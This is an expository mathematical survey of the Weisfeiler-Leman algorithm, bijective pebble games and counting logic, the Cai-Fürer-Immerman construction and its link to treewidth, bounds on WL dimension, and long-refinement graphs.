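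If the graphs have different numbers of vertices, Duplicator has no bijection to offer and loses. *On the Weisfeiler-Leman Dimension of Finite Groups* (2020) counts this as a win for Spoiler in round 0. This win has to count as occurring on the first move to match quantifier depth exactly, because a sentence needs one quantifier to express the number of vertices.

*Going deep and going wide* (2025) defines the game recursively. Duplicator can survive q moves from a position if, for every pair Spoiler may pick up, there is a bijection such that Duplicator can survive q − 1 moves from every position Spoiler can then create.

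The game captures counting because Duplicator must choose the whole bijection before learning which pair Spoiler will pebble. Suppose five vertices of G have some property and only four vertices of H do. Every bijection then sends at least one vertex with the property to a vertex without it, and Spoiler can place the pebbles on that pair.

The game for logic without counting is easier for Duplicator, who sees where Spoiler places a pebble before answering with its partner. Cai and colleagues compare a six-cycle with two disjoint copies of it. In the game without bijections and with three pebble pairs, Spoiler needs four moves, using the fact that a path of length at most three joins any two vertices in the single cycle but not in the two copies. In the bijective game Spoiler wins on the first move, because the graphs have six and twelve vertices.

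Duplicator can survive forever on the six-cycle and the two triangles if there are only two pebble pairs. Whenever Spoiler picks up a pair, at most one other pair remains on the graphs. If none remains, any bijection will do. If one remains, on vertex g of one graph and vertex h of the other, Duplicator chooses a bijection that sends g to h, the two neighbours of g to the two neighbours of h, and the three non-neighbours of g to the three of h, so the positions match wherever Spoiler places the pebbles.

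The same strategy proves Immerman and Lander's result for the three-coloured versions of these graphs. Each vertex has one neighbour of each of the other two colours and one non-neighbour of each of the three colours, so the bijection can preserve colour as well as adjacency.

With three pebble pairs, Spoiler wins in three moves. Spoiler uses the first two moves to pebble two adjacent vertices of a triangle. Duplicator's bijections must match these with two adjacent vertices of the six-cycle, or Duplicator loses immediately. On the third move, Spoiler pebbles the triangle's remaining vertex, which is adjacent to the other two. No vertex of the six-cycle is adjacent to both of the vertices already pebbled there, so Duplicator loses whichever bijection it chooses.

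Picking up a pebble corresponds to reusing a variable, and restricting this move weakens Spoiler. Raßmann, Schindling and Schweitzer (2024), in *Finite Variable Counting Logics with Restricted Requantification*, study a version of the game in which some pebble pairs must stay where Spoiler first puts them. If there are two pairs and both must stay, Duplicator wins exactly when the graphs have the same multiset of degrees. If Spoiler can pick up one of the two pairs again, Duplicator wins exactly when the multisets of neighbours' degrees also match. The two six-vertex trees from the previous section have equal degrees but different neighbours' degrees, so Spoiler can win with two pairs only by reusing a pebble. The sentence that distinguished the trees likewise reuses x but never quantifies y inside the scope of another y.

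### Colours, pebbles and formulas agree

The general theorem concerns a k-tuple a of G and a k-tuple b of H, with k at least 2. For every r, the following three statements are equivalent:

- a and b have the same colour after r rounds of k-WL.
- Duplicator can survive r moves when the first k pebble pairs start on a and b, with pair i on aᵢ and bᵢ, and pair k + 1 starts beside the graphs.
- a and b satisfy the same C^(k+1) formulas of depth at most r whose free variables are among x₁, …, x_k.

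For r = 0, each statement means that a and b have the same atomic type. The rest of the proof shows that equal colours give Duplicator a strategy, that such a strategy implies a and b satisfy the same formulas, and that satisfying the same formulas implies equal colours.

Suppose that equal colours after round r give Duplicator a strategy for r moves, and let a and b share a colour after round r + 1. Their multisets of lists are then equal, so there is a single bijection f from the vertices of G to those of H such that a[i→w] and b[i→f(w)] share a round-r colour for every vertex w and every position i. Duplicator plays f.

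If Spoiler has picked up one of the first k pairs, say pair i, the new position has k pairs on a[i→w] and b[i→f(w)]. These tuples share a round-r colour, so by assumption Duplicator can survive r more moves.

If Spoiler has instead picked up pair k + 1, all k + 1 pairs are on the graphs. Duplicator has not lost, because any two of the pebbled vertices in G appear together either in a or in one of the tuples a[i→w], and the atomic types of these tuples match those of the corresponding tuples in H. To continue, Spoiler has to pick up a pair, which leaves the remaining pebbles either on a and b or on a[i→w] and b[i→f(w)] for some i. In both cases the two tuples have the same round-r colour, so Duplicator has a strategy for r moves from there.

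Next, we turn a distinguishing formula into a strategy for Spoiler. For convenience, we allow positions with up to k + 1 pebble pairs on the graphs. We claim that if the two sides of a position disagree on a formula of depth at most r whose free variables all have pebbles on the graphs, then Spoiler can win within r moves.

If the formula has no quantifiers, the sides disagree on an equality, an edge or a label, and Spoiler has already won. Now suppose the claim holds for r and consider a formula of depth at most r + 1. It combines parts without quantifiers and parts of the form ∃≥N x_j ψ, in which ψ has depth at most r, so the sides disagree on one of these parts. If that part has a quantifier, at least N vertices satisfy ψ in one graph and fewer than N do in the other. Spoiler picks up pair j. Any bijection Duplicator chooses matches some vertex that satisfies ψ with one that does not.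 Spoiler places the pebbles on these two vertices. The sides now disagree on ψ, so by assumption Spoiler can win within r more moves.

For the last step of the proof, let c be the round-r colour of a. The formula φ_c has depth r and is true of a. If b satisfies the same formulas of depth at most r as a, then φ_c is also true of b, so b has colour c.

Cai and colleagues prove the three-way equivalence by the same kind of induction, but their game uses sets of vertices instead of bijections. Raßmann and colleagues use bijections in their induction, which covers the oblivious algorithm and logics that restrict the reuse of variables.

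For adjacent pairs in the example graphs, the number of refinement rounds, the number of game moves and the quantifier depth match exactly. An adjacent pair in a triangle and an adjacent pair in the six-cycle receive different colours in round 1. Spoiler wins in one move if two pebble pairs already lie on them. The depth-1 formula ∃z ( E(x,z) ∧ E(z,y) ), "x and y have a common neighbour", holds for the pair in the triangle but not for the one in the six-cycle.

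### What a sentence about the whole graph costs

The theorem assumes that k pebble pairs are already in place, or in logical terms that the formula has k free variables. A sentence has none, and the corresponding game starts with no pebbles on the graphs. Spoiler may therefore need up to k moves to reach the position that exposes the difference, and each of those moves adds a quantifier. With R for the first round in which the histograms of two graphs differ, and D for the least depth of a C^(k+1) sentence that distinguishes them, the bounds in Verbitsky's slides are

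R + 1 ≤ D ≤ R + k.

The upper bound comes from counting tuples one position at a time. Suppose k = 2 and some colour c occurs in different numbers in the two graphs after round R. If, for every number m, the graphs had equally many vertices x with exactly m partners y such that (x,y) has colour c, the totals would be equal. They therefore differ for some m, and for a suitable N a sentence of the form

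∃≥N x₁ ∃=m x₂ φ_c(x₁, x₂)

distinguishes the graphs. The two outer quantifiers add two levels to the depth R of φ_c. For larger k, the same argument adds one quantifier for each of the k positions.

For the lower bound, suppose the histograms agree after round r, and let ∃≥i x ψ(x) be a sentence in which ψ has depth at most r. By the theorem, whether ψ is true of a vertex u depends only on the round-r colour of the tuple (u, u, …, u). The atomic type separates tuples of this form from all others, so both graphs have equally many of them in each colour. Hence ψ is true of equally many vertices in both graphs, and the sentence has the same truth value in both. Every sentence of depth at most r + 1 is a Boolean combination of such sentences, so none distinguishes the graphs.

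For k = 1, the two bounds coincide and give the single added quantifier from the previous section. For k = 2, both bounds can be exact:

| Difference between the graphs | First round of 2-WL that shows it | Least depth in C³ |
|---|---|---|
| Number of vertices | 0 | 1 |
| Number of edges, with equally many vertices | 0 | 2 |
| Six-cycle or two triangles | 1 | 3 |

In the second row, the histogram of pairs gives the number of edges before any refinement. If the graph has no labels, a sentence of depth 1 can only count vertices, so the logic needs depth 2 to count edges.

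The earlier sentence for "the graph contains a triangle" distinguishes the six-cycle from the two triangles and has depth 3. No C³ sentence of depth 2 distinguishes them. A sentence of depth 2 never refers to more than two vertices at once, so it can be rewritten with two variables, and no C² sentence distinguishes these graphs.

Grohe and colleagues therefore state that the number of rounds equals the depth of a sentence up to an additive error of at most k. Döring and Neuen write more loosely that the number of rounds "precisely corresponds" to quantifier depth. In every row of the table, the difference between rounds and depth is larger than the number of rounds.

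If the number of rounds does not matter, the correspondence is also exact for whole graphs. The *WL dimension* of a graph is the least k for which k-WL identifies it, and Lichter and colleagues note that it is one less than the number of variables that counting logic needs to identify the graph. The six-cycle and the two triangles both have WL dimension 2. They are the only six-vertex graphs in which every vertex has degree 2, so 2-WL only has to distinguish them from each other to identify both. No fixed k is enough for all graphs, because for each k, Cai and colleagues constructed a pair of non-isomorphic graphs that k-WL cannot distinguish.

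### Who proved the theorem, and which algorithm "k-WL" names

Immerman and Lander proved the theorem for C² and stated the general case, comparing tuples within a single graph. The general proof by Cai and colleagues also covers tuples from two different graphs. In both papers, the game is played with sets of vertices instead of a bijection. Spoiler chooses a set A of vertices in one graph, and Duplicator answers with a set B of equal size in the other. Spoiler then places a pebble on a vertex of B, and Duplicator places the matching pebble on a vertex of A.

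*Pebble games with algebraic rules* (2012) attributes the version of the pebble game with bijections to the logician Lauri Hella, and so do Raßmann and colleagues. Hella's *Logical hierarchies in PTIME* (1992) is about generalized quantifiers, which it classifies by how many variables they bind in each formula, and counting quantifiers bind one.

The two games have the same winner after the same number of moves, since both characterize agreement on C^k formulas of the corresponding depth. A winning strategy for Duplicator in the bijective game also directly gives one in the other game, because Duplicator can reply to any set A with the set of its partners under the bijection f. The bijective game is often more convenient in proofs because Duplicator needs only one bijection per move instead of a response to every possible set.

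Döring and Neuen credit the k-WL algorithm to Immerman and Lander and, independently, to László Babai and Rudolf Mathon. According to Cai and colleagues, Babai named the algorithm, and Weisfeiler's book contains only a possibly weaker method called deep stabilization. That method gives k − 1 or k − 2 chosen vertices unique colours and then runs the one- or two-dimensional algorithm.

Since then, different communities have come to use the name "k-WL" for different algorithms:

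| Name here | What it colours | What a round keeps for each new vertex w | Logic | Other names in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-WL | Vertices | The colour of w, if w is a neighbour | C² | Colour refinement, vertex refinement, naive vertex classification |
| k-WL, k ≥ 2 | k-tuples | All k colours together in one list | C^(k+1) | "k-WL" in logic and isomorphism testing, "folklore k-WL" in machine learning; for k = 2, the classical algorithm |
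| Oblivious k-WL, k ≥ 2 | k-tuples | k colours, in a separate multiset for each position | C^k | "k-WL" in many machine-learning papers, k-OWL |

Grohe proved that oblivious (k + 1)-WL distinguishes the same graphs as k-WL. In Raßmann and colleagues' round-by-round restatement of the reason, two (k + 1)-tuples have the same oblivious colour after r rounds exactly when they have the same atomic type and deleting the entry at any given position from both leaves k-tuples with the same k-WL colour after r rounds. The separate multisets in oblivious WL do not record which tuples came from substituting the same vertex, and the extra position in the tuple makes up for this loss.

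The oblivious version is closer to the pebble game. A (k + 1)-tuple describes a position with every pebble pair on the graphs, and each multiset describes what can happen when Spoiler moves one particular pair. Raßmann and colleagues therefore use this version to model pebbles that Spoiler cannot pick up again.

The number of rounds needed to distinguish two graphs can differ between the versions. Oblivious 3-WL distinguishes the two triangles from the six-cycle in round 0, because three mutually adjacent vertices have an atomic type that no triple in the six-cycle has, while 2-WL needs one round. A result about "3-WL" in the oblivious convention concerns 2-WL and C³ in the terms used here. In that convention, "1-WL" and "2-WL" distinguish exactly the same graphs. The shift by one matters when papers use a value of k to describe the power of neural networks that work on tuples.

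## Graphs that need many variables: the Cai, Fürer and Immerman construction

Distinguishing the six-cycle from the two triangles takes three variables. In 1992 Cai and colleagues showed that no fixed number of variables is enough to distinguish every pair of non-isomorphic graphs. Their construction starts from a connected *base graph* G and produces two larger graphs, X(G) and X̃(G), which are identical except that two parallel edges in X(G) cross in X̃(G). Detecting the crossing takes a parity count over the whole graph, but a formula with few variables can refer to only a few places at a time.

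### Gadgets, links and one twist

Each vertex u of the base graph becomes a small graph called a *gadget*. For every neighbour v of u, the gadget contains a pair of *link vertices*, a(u,v) and b(u,v). It also contains one *middle vertex* for every even-sized set of neighbours of u, including the empty set. For each neighbour v, the middle vertex for a set m has an edge to a(u,v) if v belongs to m, and to b(u,v) if it does not. A base vertex of degree d has 2^(d−1) even-sized sets of neighbours, so its gadget has 2d + 2^(d−1) vertices.

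For a base vertex with neighbours 1, 2 and 3, the gadget has six link vertices and four middle vertices. With a₁ short for a(u,1), and so on, the edges are these:

| Middle vertex | Link to pair 1 | Link to pair 2 | Link to pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
| {1, 2} | a₁ | a₂ | b₃ |
| {1, 3} | a₁ | b₂ | a₃ |
| {2, 3} | b₁ | a₂ | a₃ |

Any two rows agree in exactly one column, so any two middle vertices share exactly one link vertex. The gadget is therefore K4, the complete graph on the four middle vertices, with a link vertex inserted in each of its six edges. The two link vertices in a pair lie on opposite edges.

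The construction relies on the fact that any automorphism of the gadget that sends every pair to itself swaps a with b in an even number of pairs. Let s be the set of neighbours whose pairs the automorphism swaps. The middle vertex ∅ is adjacent to every b, so its image is adjacent to the a's of the pairs in s and to the b's of all the others. The gadget has such a middle vertex only if s has even size. Conversely, for every s of even size, there is an automorphism that swaps exactly the pairs in s. It sends each middle vertex m to the set of neighbours that belong to exactly one of m and s.

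X(G) connects the gadgets with two edges for every base edge uv, one from a(u,v) to a(v,u) and one from b(u,v) to b(v,u). X̃(G) has the same edges except at one base edge, where a(u,v) is adjacent to b(v,u) and b(u,v) to a(v,u). This exchange is called the *twist*. Cai and colleagues also gave each gadget, and each pair within it, its own colour, so an isomorphism must send every gadget and every pair to itself.

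If the base graph is a triangle, each gadget has four link vertices and two middle vertices. X(G) is then two separate nine-cycles, and the twist joins them into one 18-cycle. Chen and colleagues picture the two nine-cycles on opposite faces of a paper strip that the twist turns into a Möbius strip. X(G) and its twisted version are larger versions of the two triangles and the six-cycle.

With K4 as the base graph, X(K4) and X̃(K4) each have four gadgets of ten vertices, so each graph has 40 vertices. Each middle vertex is adjacent to three link vertices. Each link vertex is adjacent to two middle vertices and one link vertex of another gadget. Every vertex therefore has degree 3, so each graph has 60 edges.

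### The parity argument

Suppose that h is a colour-preserving isomorphism from X(G) to X̃(G). Within each gadget, h acts as an automorphism, so it swaps an even number of pairs. The total number of swaps over all gadgets is therefore even.

We now count the same swaps along the base edges. Each base edge uv has two pairs, one at each end. If uv has no twist, h must map the edge between a(u,v) and a(v,u) to an edge, so it swaps both pairs or neither. At the twisted edge, h must swap exactly one pair. The total is therefore odd, which is a contradiction, so the graphs are not isomorphic. For K4, there are twelve pairs: the five untwisted edges contribute 0 or 2 swaps each, and the twisted edge contributes 1.

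The argument can also be written as a system of linear equations modulo 2. Let s(u,v) be 1 if h swaps the pair a(u,v), b(u,v), and 0 otherwise. For the gadget at each base vertex u, the sum of s(u,v) over all neighbours v must be 0. For each base edge uv, s(u,v) + s(v,u) must be 1 if the edge has the twist, and 0 otherwise. Every unknown occurs in exactly two equations, so adding all the equations gives 0 = 1. Gaussian elimination detects this contradiction in polynomial time.

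Chen and colleagues prove that X(G) and X̃(G) remain non-isomorphic without the colours. If every base vertex has degree at least 3, two vertices lie on a common cycle of length at most 8 exactly when they belong to the same gadget, because any cycle through several gadgets has length at least 9. Any isomorphism between the uncoloured graphs would therefore send gadgets to gadgets. Undoing its permutation of the gadgets would give an isomorphism that respects the colours, which the parity argument rules out. Cai and colleagues had noted that extra pieces of graph could replace the colours, but marking about k gadgets this way increases the number of vertices from order k to order k². It also raises the degrees, whereas deleting the colours from the construction on a cubic base graph (one in which every vertex has degree 3) leaves the degrees at 3.

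### How Duplicator keeps the twist away from the pebbles

Up to isomorphism, X̃(G) is the same graph whichever edge has the twist. Suppose the twist is at the base edge uv, and u has another neighbour w. The gadget of u has an automorphism that swaps the two vertices in the pair for v and the two vertices in the pair for w, because the number of swapped pairs is even. This automorphism turns the graph with a twist at uv into the graph with a twist at uw, and it moves no vertex outside the gadget of u. Repeating this step moves the twist along any path in the base graph. If a second twist reaches the same edge, the two cancel.

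In the bijective pebble game, Duplicator uses these moves to hide the difference. The map that sends every vertex of X(G) to the vertex of the same name in X̃(G) preserves all edges and non-edges except among the four link vertices at the twisted edge. Call this base edge the *fault* of the map. By swapping pairs, Duplicator can change the map so that its only fault lies on any other base edge. Two facts decide whether this helps:

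- A fault on uv can cost Duplicator the game only if there are pebbles in both the gadget of u and the gadget of v.
- Duplicator can carry the fault through a gadget only if it contains no pebbles, because the step changes the partners of the vertices there.

The pebble game therefore becomes a cops-and-robber game on the base graph. Cops stand on the vertices whose gadgets contain pebbles, and a robber, representing the fault, sits on an edge. In each move, one cop takes off and announces where it will land. Before it lands, the robber may run any distance through vertices without cops. The cops catch the robber when they occupy both ends of its edge, as in the edge version of the game in *Going deep and going wide*.

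Duplicator has to offer a complete bijection before Spoiler reveals where the pebble will go. *Going deep and going wide* solves this by constructing a separate map for each base vertex v. Duplicator works out where the robber would run if the cop were about to land on v, and moves the fault there. Duplicator uses the resulting map only to match the vertices in the gadget of v. The map for v sends the gadget of v to itself, so the maps restricted to their gadgets combine into a bijection.

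Once Spoiler has placed the pebble in the gadget of v, Duplicator continues with the map prepared for v. This map agrees with the previous one at every pebble that stayed in place, because the robber's route avoided those gadgets. Its fault does not lie between two pebbled gadgets, because the robber is still free. The pebbled vertices therefore match, and Duplicator survives as long as the robber does.

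Three cops can never catch the robber on K4. Suppose they stand on vertices 1, 2 and 3 while the robber hides in the edge between 3 and 4. If the cop on vertex 1 leaves for vertex 4, the robber moves through 4 before the cop lands and hides in the edge between 4 and 1, whose end at 1 is now free. The same escape works every time. Duplicator can therefore keep playing forever with three pebble pairs, so neither a C³ sentence nor 2-WL can distinguish the two 40-vertex graphs. Four cops can catch the robber by occupying all four vertices of K4.

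### Treewidth decides how many pebbles Spoiler needs

*Treewidth* measures how closely a graph resembles a tree. A tree decomposition assigns a set of vertices, called a bag, to each node of a tree. Both ends of every edge of the graph must share some bag, and the bags that contain any given vertex must form a connected part of the tree. The width of the decomposition is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the treewidth of the graph is the smallest width of any of its tree decompositions. A tree with at least one edge has treewidth 1, a cycle has treewidth 2, and K4 has treewidth 3.

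A decomposition with bags of at most k vertices gives k cops a winning strategy. They occupy one bag and then move from bag to bag towards the robber, while the cops on vertices shared by neighbouring bags block the way back. If the treewidth is at least k, the robber can evade k cops forever. Duplicator then survives with k pebble pairs, so X(G) and X̃(G) satisfy the same sentences of C^k.

If the treewidth is less than k, Spoiler wins with k pairs of pebbles by following the cops' winning strategy. When k is at least 3, Spoiler places each pebble on a middle vertex of the gadget where the cop lands. Duplicator's reply fixes which pairs count as swapped in that gadget, because Spoiler can exploit any later departure from that choice by pebbling a link vertex.

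Spoiler can now use the parity argument to locate a fault. Removing the cops' vertices from the base graph may break it into several parts. The gadgets inside a part contribute an even number of swaps, so the parity of the number of faulty edges touching that part depends only on the position of the twist and on the swaps in the surrounding pebbled gadgets. Duplicator cannot change this parity while those pebbles stay. The total number of faults is odd, so unless a fault already lies between two cops, some part is touched by an odd number of faulty edges, and Spoiler treats that part as the robber's hiding place.

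When the cops win, a fault lies on an edge uv with pebbles at both ends. Spoiler uses a third pair of pebbles to pebble a(u,v), then moves the pair from the middle of u's gadget to a(v,u). Duplicator's earlier replies determine the partners of a(u,v) and a(v,u), and these partners are not adjacent in X̃(G). Raßmann and colleagues match the two games move for move, even when some pebbles, and the corresponding cops, must stay where they are first placed.

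If the base graph is a tree, Spoiler can win with two pairs of pebbles. Spoiler starts in the gadget of a leaf and forces a mismatch between a and b vertices from one gadget to the next. This ends at another leaf, whose gadget has only one pair of a and b vertices, so the mismatch can go no further.

For every k, X(G) and X̃(G) satisfy the same C^k sentences if and only if G has treewidth at least k. Equivalently, the treewidth of G is the smallest dimension in which the Weisfeiler-Leman algorithm distinguishes them. Chen and colleagues prove this with and without colours, and credit Dawar and Richerby with discovering the connection for coloured graphs. The earlier argument by Cai and colleagues used the size of the separators in the base graph G.

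| Base graph | Treewidth | Vertices in X(G) | Fewest variables that distinguish the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single edge | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Triangle | 2 | 18 | 3 |
| K4 | 3 | 40 | 4 |
| K5 | 4 | 80 | 5 |

If L^k, which has only the ordinary quantifiers, cannot distinguish the coloured twisted and untwisted graphs, then C^k, which adds counting quantifiers, cannot either. Without colours, counting can help. For a base path with three edges, the untwisted graph consists of two paths with 7 and 9 edges, and the twisted graph consists of two paths with 8 edges each. C² distinguishes these graphs but L² does not. Chen and colleagues leave open whether counting can also help with three or more variables.

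### A linear number of variables

Complete base graphs have high treewidth, but the construction turns them into very large graphs because the size of a gadget grows exponentially with the degree. Square grids have degree at most 4, though a grid with N vertices has a treewidth of only about √N.

Cai and colleagues used cubic *expanders*, which are sparse graphs in which every set of up to half the vertices has many edges leaving it. Any graph of treewidth t has a set of at most t + 1 vertices whose removal leaves no connected part with more than half of the vertices. In an expander, every such set contains at least a fixed fraction of all the vertices, so the treewidth is at least cN for some constant c > 0. With ten vertices per gadget, X(G) has n = 10N vertices, so distinguishing it from X̃(G) takes more than cn/10 variables, which grows linearly with n.

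A smaller gadget improves the constant. One can leave out the link vertices and directly join two middle vertices of neighbouring gadgets if they correspond to the same choice between a and b for the base edge connecting the gadgets. At the twisted edge, one joins those that correspond to different choices. This reduces each cubic gadget from ten vertices to four. Schneider and Schweitzer, in *An Upper Bound on the Weisfeiler-Leman Dimension*, note that a random cubic graph with N vertices almost surely has treewidth at least 0.04201N. Dividing by four gives their lower bound of 0.0105027n − o(n) on the WL dimension of some n-vertex graphs, where o(n) is a term that becomes negligible relative to n.

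The construction also shows that each additional variable makes counting logic more expressive. For each k, Chen and colleagues obtain two uncoloured graphs, with a number of vertices proportional to k, that C^(k+1) distinguishes but C^k does not. An earlier proof by Martin Otto needed graphs of exponential size. Compressed versions of the construction force refinement to run for many rounds.

k-WL is not a complete isomorphism test for any fixed k, but Lichter and colleagues point out that László Babai's quasipolynomial-time isomorphism test runs it as a subroutine with k proportional to log n. The rest of Babai's algorithm uses group theory, which can handle graphs of high WL dimension.

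### How many variables are always enough

Upper bounds on the WL dimension come from *individualising* vertices, which means giving each chosen vertex its own colour. If k-WL identifies a graph after one vertex is individualised, then (k + 1)-WL identifies the original graph, because in the logic an extra variable can refer to that vertex throughout. So if colour refinement gives every vertex a different colour after s vertices are individualised, the dimension is at most s + 1.

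This method alone gives poor bounds. A complete graph with n vertices needs n − 1 individualisations, although it is one of the simplest graphs. Kiefer and Neuen (2024), in *Bounding the Weisfeiler–Leman Dimension via a Depth Analysis of I/R-Trees*, therefore allow two further operations that do not count towards the bound. The first exchanges edges and non-edges between any two colour classes, or within a single class. The second treats the connected components separately. The first operation turns a complete graph into isolated vertices without any individualisation.

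In a six-cycle, individualising one vertex leaves two pairs of vertices that colour refinement cannot separate, so the plain method needs a second individualisation. With the extra operations, one individualisation is enough. The individualised vertex is adjacent to both vertices of one pair, so an exchange removes those edges, and another removes the edges at the opposite vertex. Two separate edges remain, each with ends of different colours, and a last exchange removes them.

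Kiefer and Neuen prove that n/4 + o(n) individualisations always suffice when the refinement steps use 2-WL, so the WL dimension is at most n/4 + o(n). They also show that it is at most 2r/3 + 3 for graphs with a vertex cover of size r.

Schneider and Schweitzer lowered the general bound to 0.15n + o(n) at ICALP 2025. They work with the stable colouring of 2-WL and first break up the very large classes by individualising a number of vertices that is small compared with n. Classes of at most three vertices can be removed without changing the dimension. If all remaining classes have at most seven vertices, further reductions leave each class interacting with at most three others, and known bounds on the treewidth of cubic graphs then limit the dimension to 0.05n + o(n). Larger classes raise the bound to 0.15n + o(n). The four-vertex gadgets of a cubic base graph are classes that each interact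 with three others, and Schneider and Schweitzer remark that the Cai-Fürer-Immerman graphs appear naturally in their analysis.

| Work | Lower bound for some n-vertex graphs | Upper bound for all n-vertex graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Pikhurko, Veith and Verbitsky (2006) | 0.00465n | about n/2 |
| Simon Lutz, bachelor's thesis | – | n/3 + 2 |
| Kiefer and Neuen | n/96 − o(n), about 0.0104n | n/4 + o(n) |
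| Schneider and Schweitzer | 0.0105027n − o(n) | 0.15n + o(n) |

The best upper and lower bounds still differ by a factor of about fourteen, but the upper bound shows that counting saves variables. Without counting quantifiers, some pairs of graphs with n vertices each need (n + 1)/2 variables to distinguish them, and Pikhurko, Veith and Verbitsky showed that (n + 3)/2 always suffice. With counting, 0.15n + o(n) are enough.

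### Graph classes where a fixed dimension suffices

Many familiar classes of graphs have bounded WL dimension. A graph is planar if one can draw it in the plane without crossing edges. Kiefer, Ponomarenko and Schweitzer proved that planar graphs have WL dimension at most 3, so four variables are enough to identify a planar graph of any size.

The gadget shows why the lower bound does not apply to planar graphs. In a gadget of degree 3, the two link vertices of a pair lie on opposite edges of a K4. If the base graph is cubic, a path through the neighbouring gadget also connects them. K4 with such a connection contains K₃,₃, the graph in which each of three vertices is adjacent to each of three others, and no planar graph contains K₃,₃. X(G) is therefore never planar for a cubic base graph, even if the base graph is planar.

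Grohe proved a more general result about *minors*, the graphs obtained from a graph by deleting vertices and edges and merging the ends of edges. For every graph H, the graphs that do not have H as a minor have WL dimension at most some bound that depends on H. Planar graphs are an example, since none has K₃,₃ as a minor. So if a family of graphs has unbounded WL dimension, every graph is a minor of some graph in the family.

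Bounding the degree does not bound the dimension. Chen and colleagues' uncoloured graphs have unbounded dimension even though all their vertices have degree 3. Dense graphs can still be easy to identify. Schneider and Schweitzer list graphs of bounded clique-width, which include all complete graphs, among the classes of bounded dimension. In every class of bounded dimension, k-WL with a fixed k decides isomorphism in polynomial time.

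### Why counting logic does not capture polynomial time

Cai and colleagues also settled whether *fixed-point logic with counting* *captures polynomial time*, meaning that its sentences express exactly the graph properties that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time. This logic, which had been the leading candidate, adds counting and a form of recursion to first-order logic. With recursion, a sentence can express that a graph is connected, for example, by starting with one vertex and adding neighbours until the set stops growing. Polynomial-time algorithms can evaluate every sentence of this logic, and researchers had hoped that, conversely, every polynomial-time property could be expressed by a sentence.

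The construction refutes this. Every sentence has a fixed number of variables k, and recursion does not help it distinguish graphs that satisfy the same C^k sentences. For a base graph G of treewidth at least k, the sentence therefore has the same truth value in X(G) and X̃(G). However, a polynomial-time algorithm accepts X(G) and rejects X̃(G) for every base graph G. If the graphs are coloured, the algorithm only has to solve the linear equations modulo 2. But the number of colours grows with the base graph, and a sentence can mention only a fixed number of them, which leaves a gap in the argument. Chen and colleagues close this gap with an algorithm for the graphs without colours.

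Logicians then looked for stronger candidates. Blass, Gurevich and Shelah introduced *choiceless polynomial time*, in which a program can build sets of vertices, sets of such sets and so on, but cannot arbitrarily pick one of several elements that look alike. Dawar, Richerby and Rossman (2006), in *Choiceless polynomial time, counting and the Cai-Fürer-Immerman graphs*, showed that such a program can tell the untwisted graphs from the twisted ones. They also proved that no program with a fixed limit on how deeply it nests its sets can do this.

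Lichter and Schweitzer (2024), in *Choiceless Polynomial Time with Witnessed Symmetric Choice*, called choiceless polynomial time the only promising candidate left. They extended it with *witnessed choice*, which lets a program pick an element if it supplies automorphisms that show the alternatives are interchangeable. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, which the complexity theorist Fortnow (2026) described in *Open No More*. Item 243 in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) on Fortnow's website separates choiceless counting from polynomial time and from witnessed choice.

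## How many rounds refinement can take, and so how deep formulas must be

Even when k + 1 variables are enough to distinguish two graphs, the sentence that does so may need deeply nested quantifiers. If k-WL needs r rounds to distinguish the graphs, the least quantifier depth of such a sentence is between r + 1 and r + k, so a bound on rounds also gives a bound on depth. Kiefer and de Mel note that colour refinement almost surely takes two rounds on a random graph. In the worst case over all graphs with n vertices, the number of rounds grows linearly in n for k = 1 and k = 2, and faster than linearly for every larger k. The number of rounds also limits parallel computation, because the rounds of colour refinement have to run one after another even with one processor per vertex.

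### Colour refinement can take n − 1 rounds

Colour refinement takes at most n − 1 rounds on a graph with n vertices. To reach this limit, a graph has to gain exactly one colour class in every round and end with a different colour on every vertex. A path settles after only about n/2 rounds because of its mirror symmetry. Graphs that do take n − 1 rounds are called *long-refinement graphs*, and for a long time nobody knew whether any existed. After an exhaustive computer search among graphs of low degree, Kiefer and McKay (2020) found infinitely many, the smallest with ten vertices.

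One long-refinement graph has twelve vertices in six pairs, {1, 1′} to {6, 6′}. Its edges are these:

- Two parallel paths run through the pairs, 1–2–3–4–5–6 and 1′–2′–3′–4′–5′–6′.
- An edge joins the two vertices of pair 3, of pair 4 and of pair 6.
- Vertex 1 is adjacent to both vertices of pair 5, and vertex 1′ to both vertices of pair 6.

Vertices 2 and 2′ have degree 2, and all the others have degree 3. Each round splits a single class:

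| Round | Class that splits | Result | What separates the vertices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All twelve vertices | {2, 2′} and the other ten | Degree |
| 2 | The other ten | {1, 1′, 3, 3′} and {4, 4′, 5, 5′, 6, 6′} | A neighbour in pair 2 |
| 3 | {1, 1′, 3, 3′} | {1, 1′} and {3, 3′} | A neighbour in the same class |
| 4 | {4, 4′, 5, 5′, 6, 6′} | {4, 4′} and {5, 5′, 6, 6′} | A neighbour in pair 3 |
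| 5 | {5, 5′, 6, 6′} | {5, 5′} and {6, 6′} | A neighbour in pair 4 |
| 6 | {1, 1′} | 1 and 1′ | Two neighbours in pair 5, or two in pair 6 |
| 7 to 11 | Pairs 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, one per round | Single vertices | The split of the pair before |

The first five rounds break the graph into pairs. Separating pair 5 from pair 6 then splits pair 1, and that split spreads along the two paths until it reaches vertices 6 and 6′ in round 11. So 6 and 6′ satisfy the same C² formulas with one free variable up to quantifier depth 10, but differ on one of depth 11.

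Kiefer and de Mel write this graph as the string S011XX, with one symbol for each pair in the order in which the pairs finally split. S stands for the pair that splits first, 0 for a pair of degree 2, 1 for a pair of degree 3, and the two X's for the pairs whose separation starts the last phase. In 2025 they proved that every long-refinement graph with degrees 2 and 3 has a string of this kind, and they listed all the strings that work, which give four single graphs and nine infinite families. Apart from the twelve-vertex example, none of these graphs has a vertex count that leaves remainder 6 or 12 when divided by 18.

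Their classification covers all long-refinement graphs of degree at most 4. There are twelve with degrees 2 and 4, infinitely many with degrees 3 and 4, and exactly one with degrees 1 and 3. That one can be built from the example by adding a vertex adjacent to 2 and 2′, then attaching a vertex of degree 1 to the new vertex. Each addition delays the rest of the process by one round. Exchanging edges and non-edges does not change the number of rounds, so the classification also covers graphs in which every vertex has degree at least n − 5. The remaining cases are open, and long-refinement graphs of higher degree may still exist at the missing sizes.

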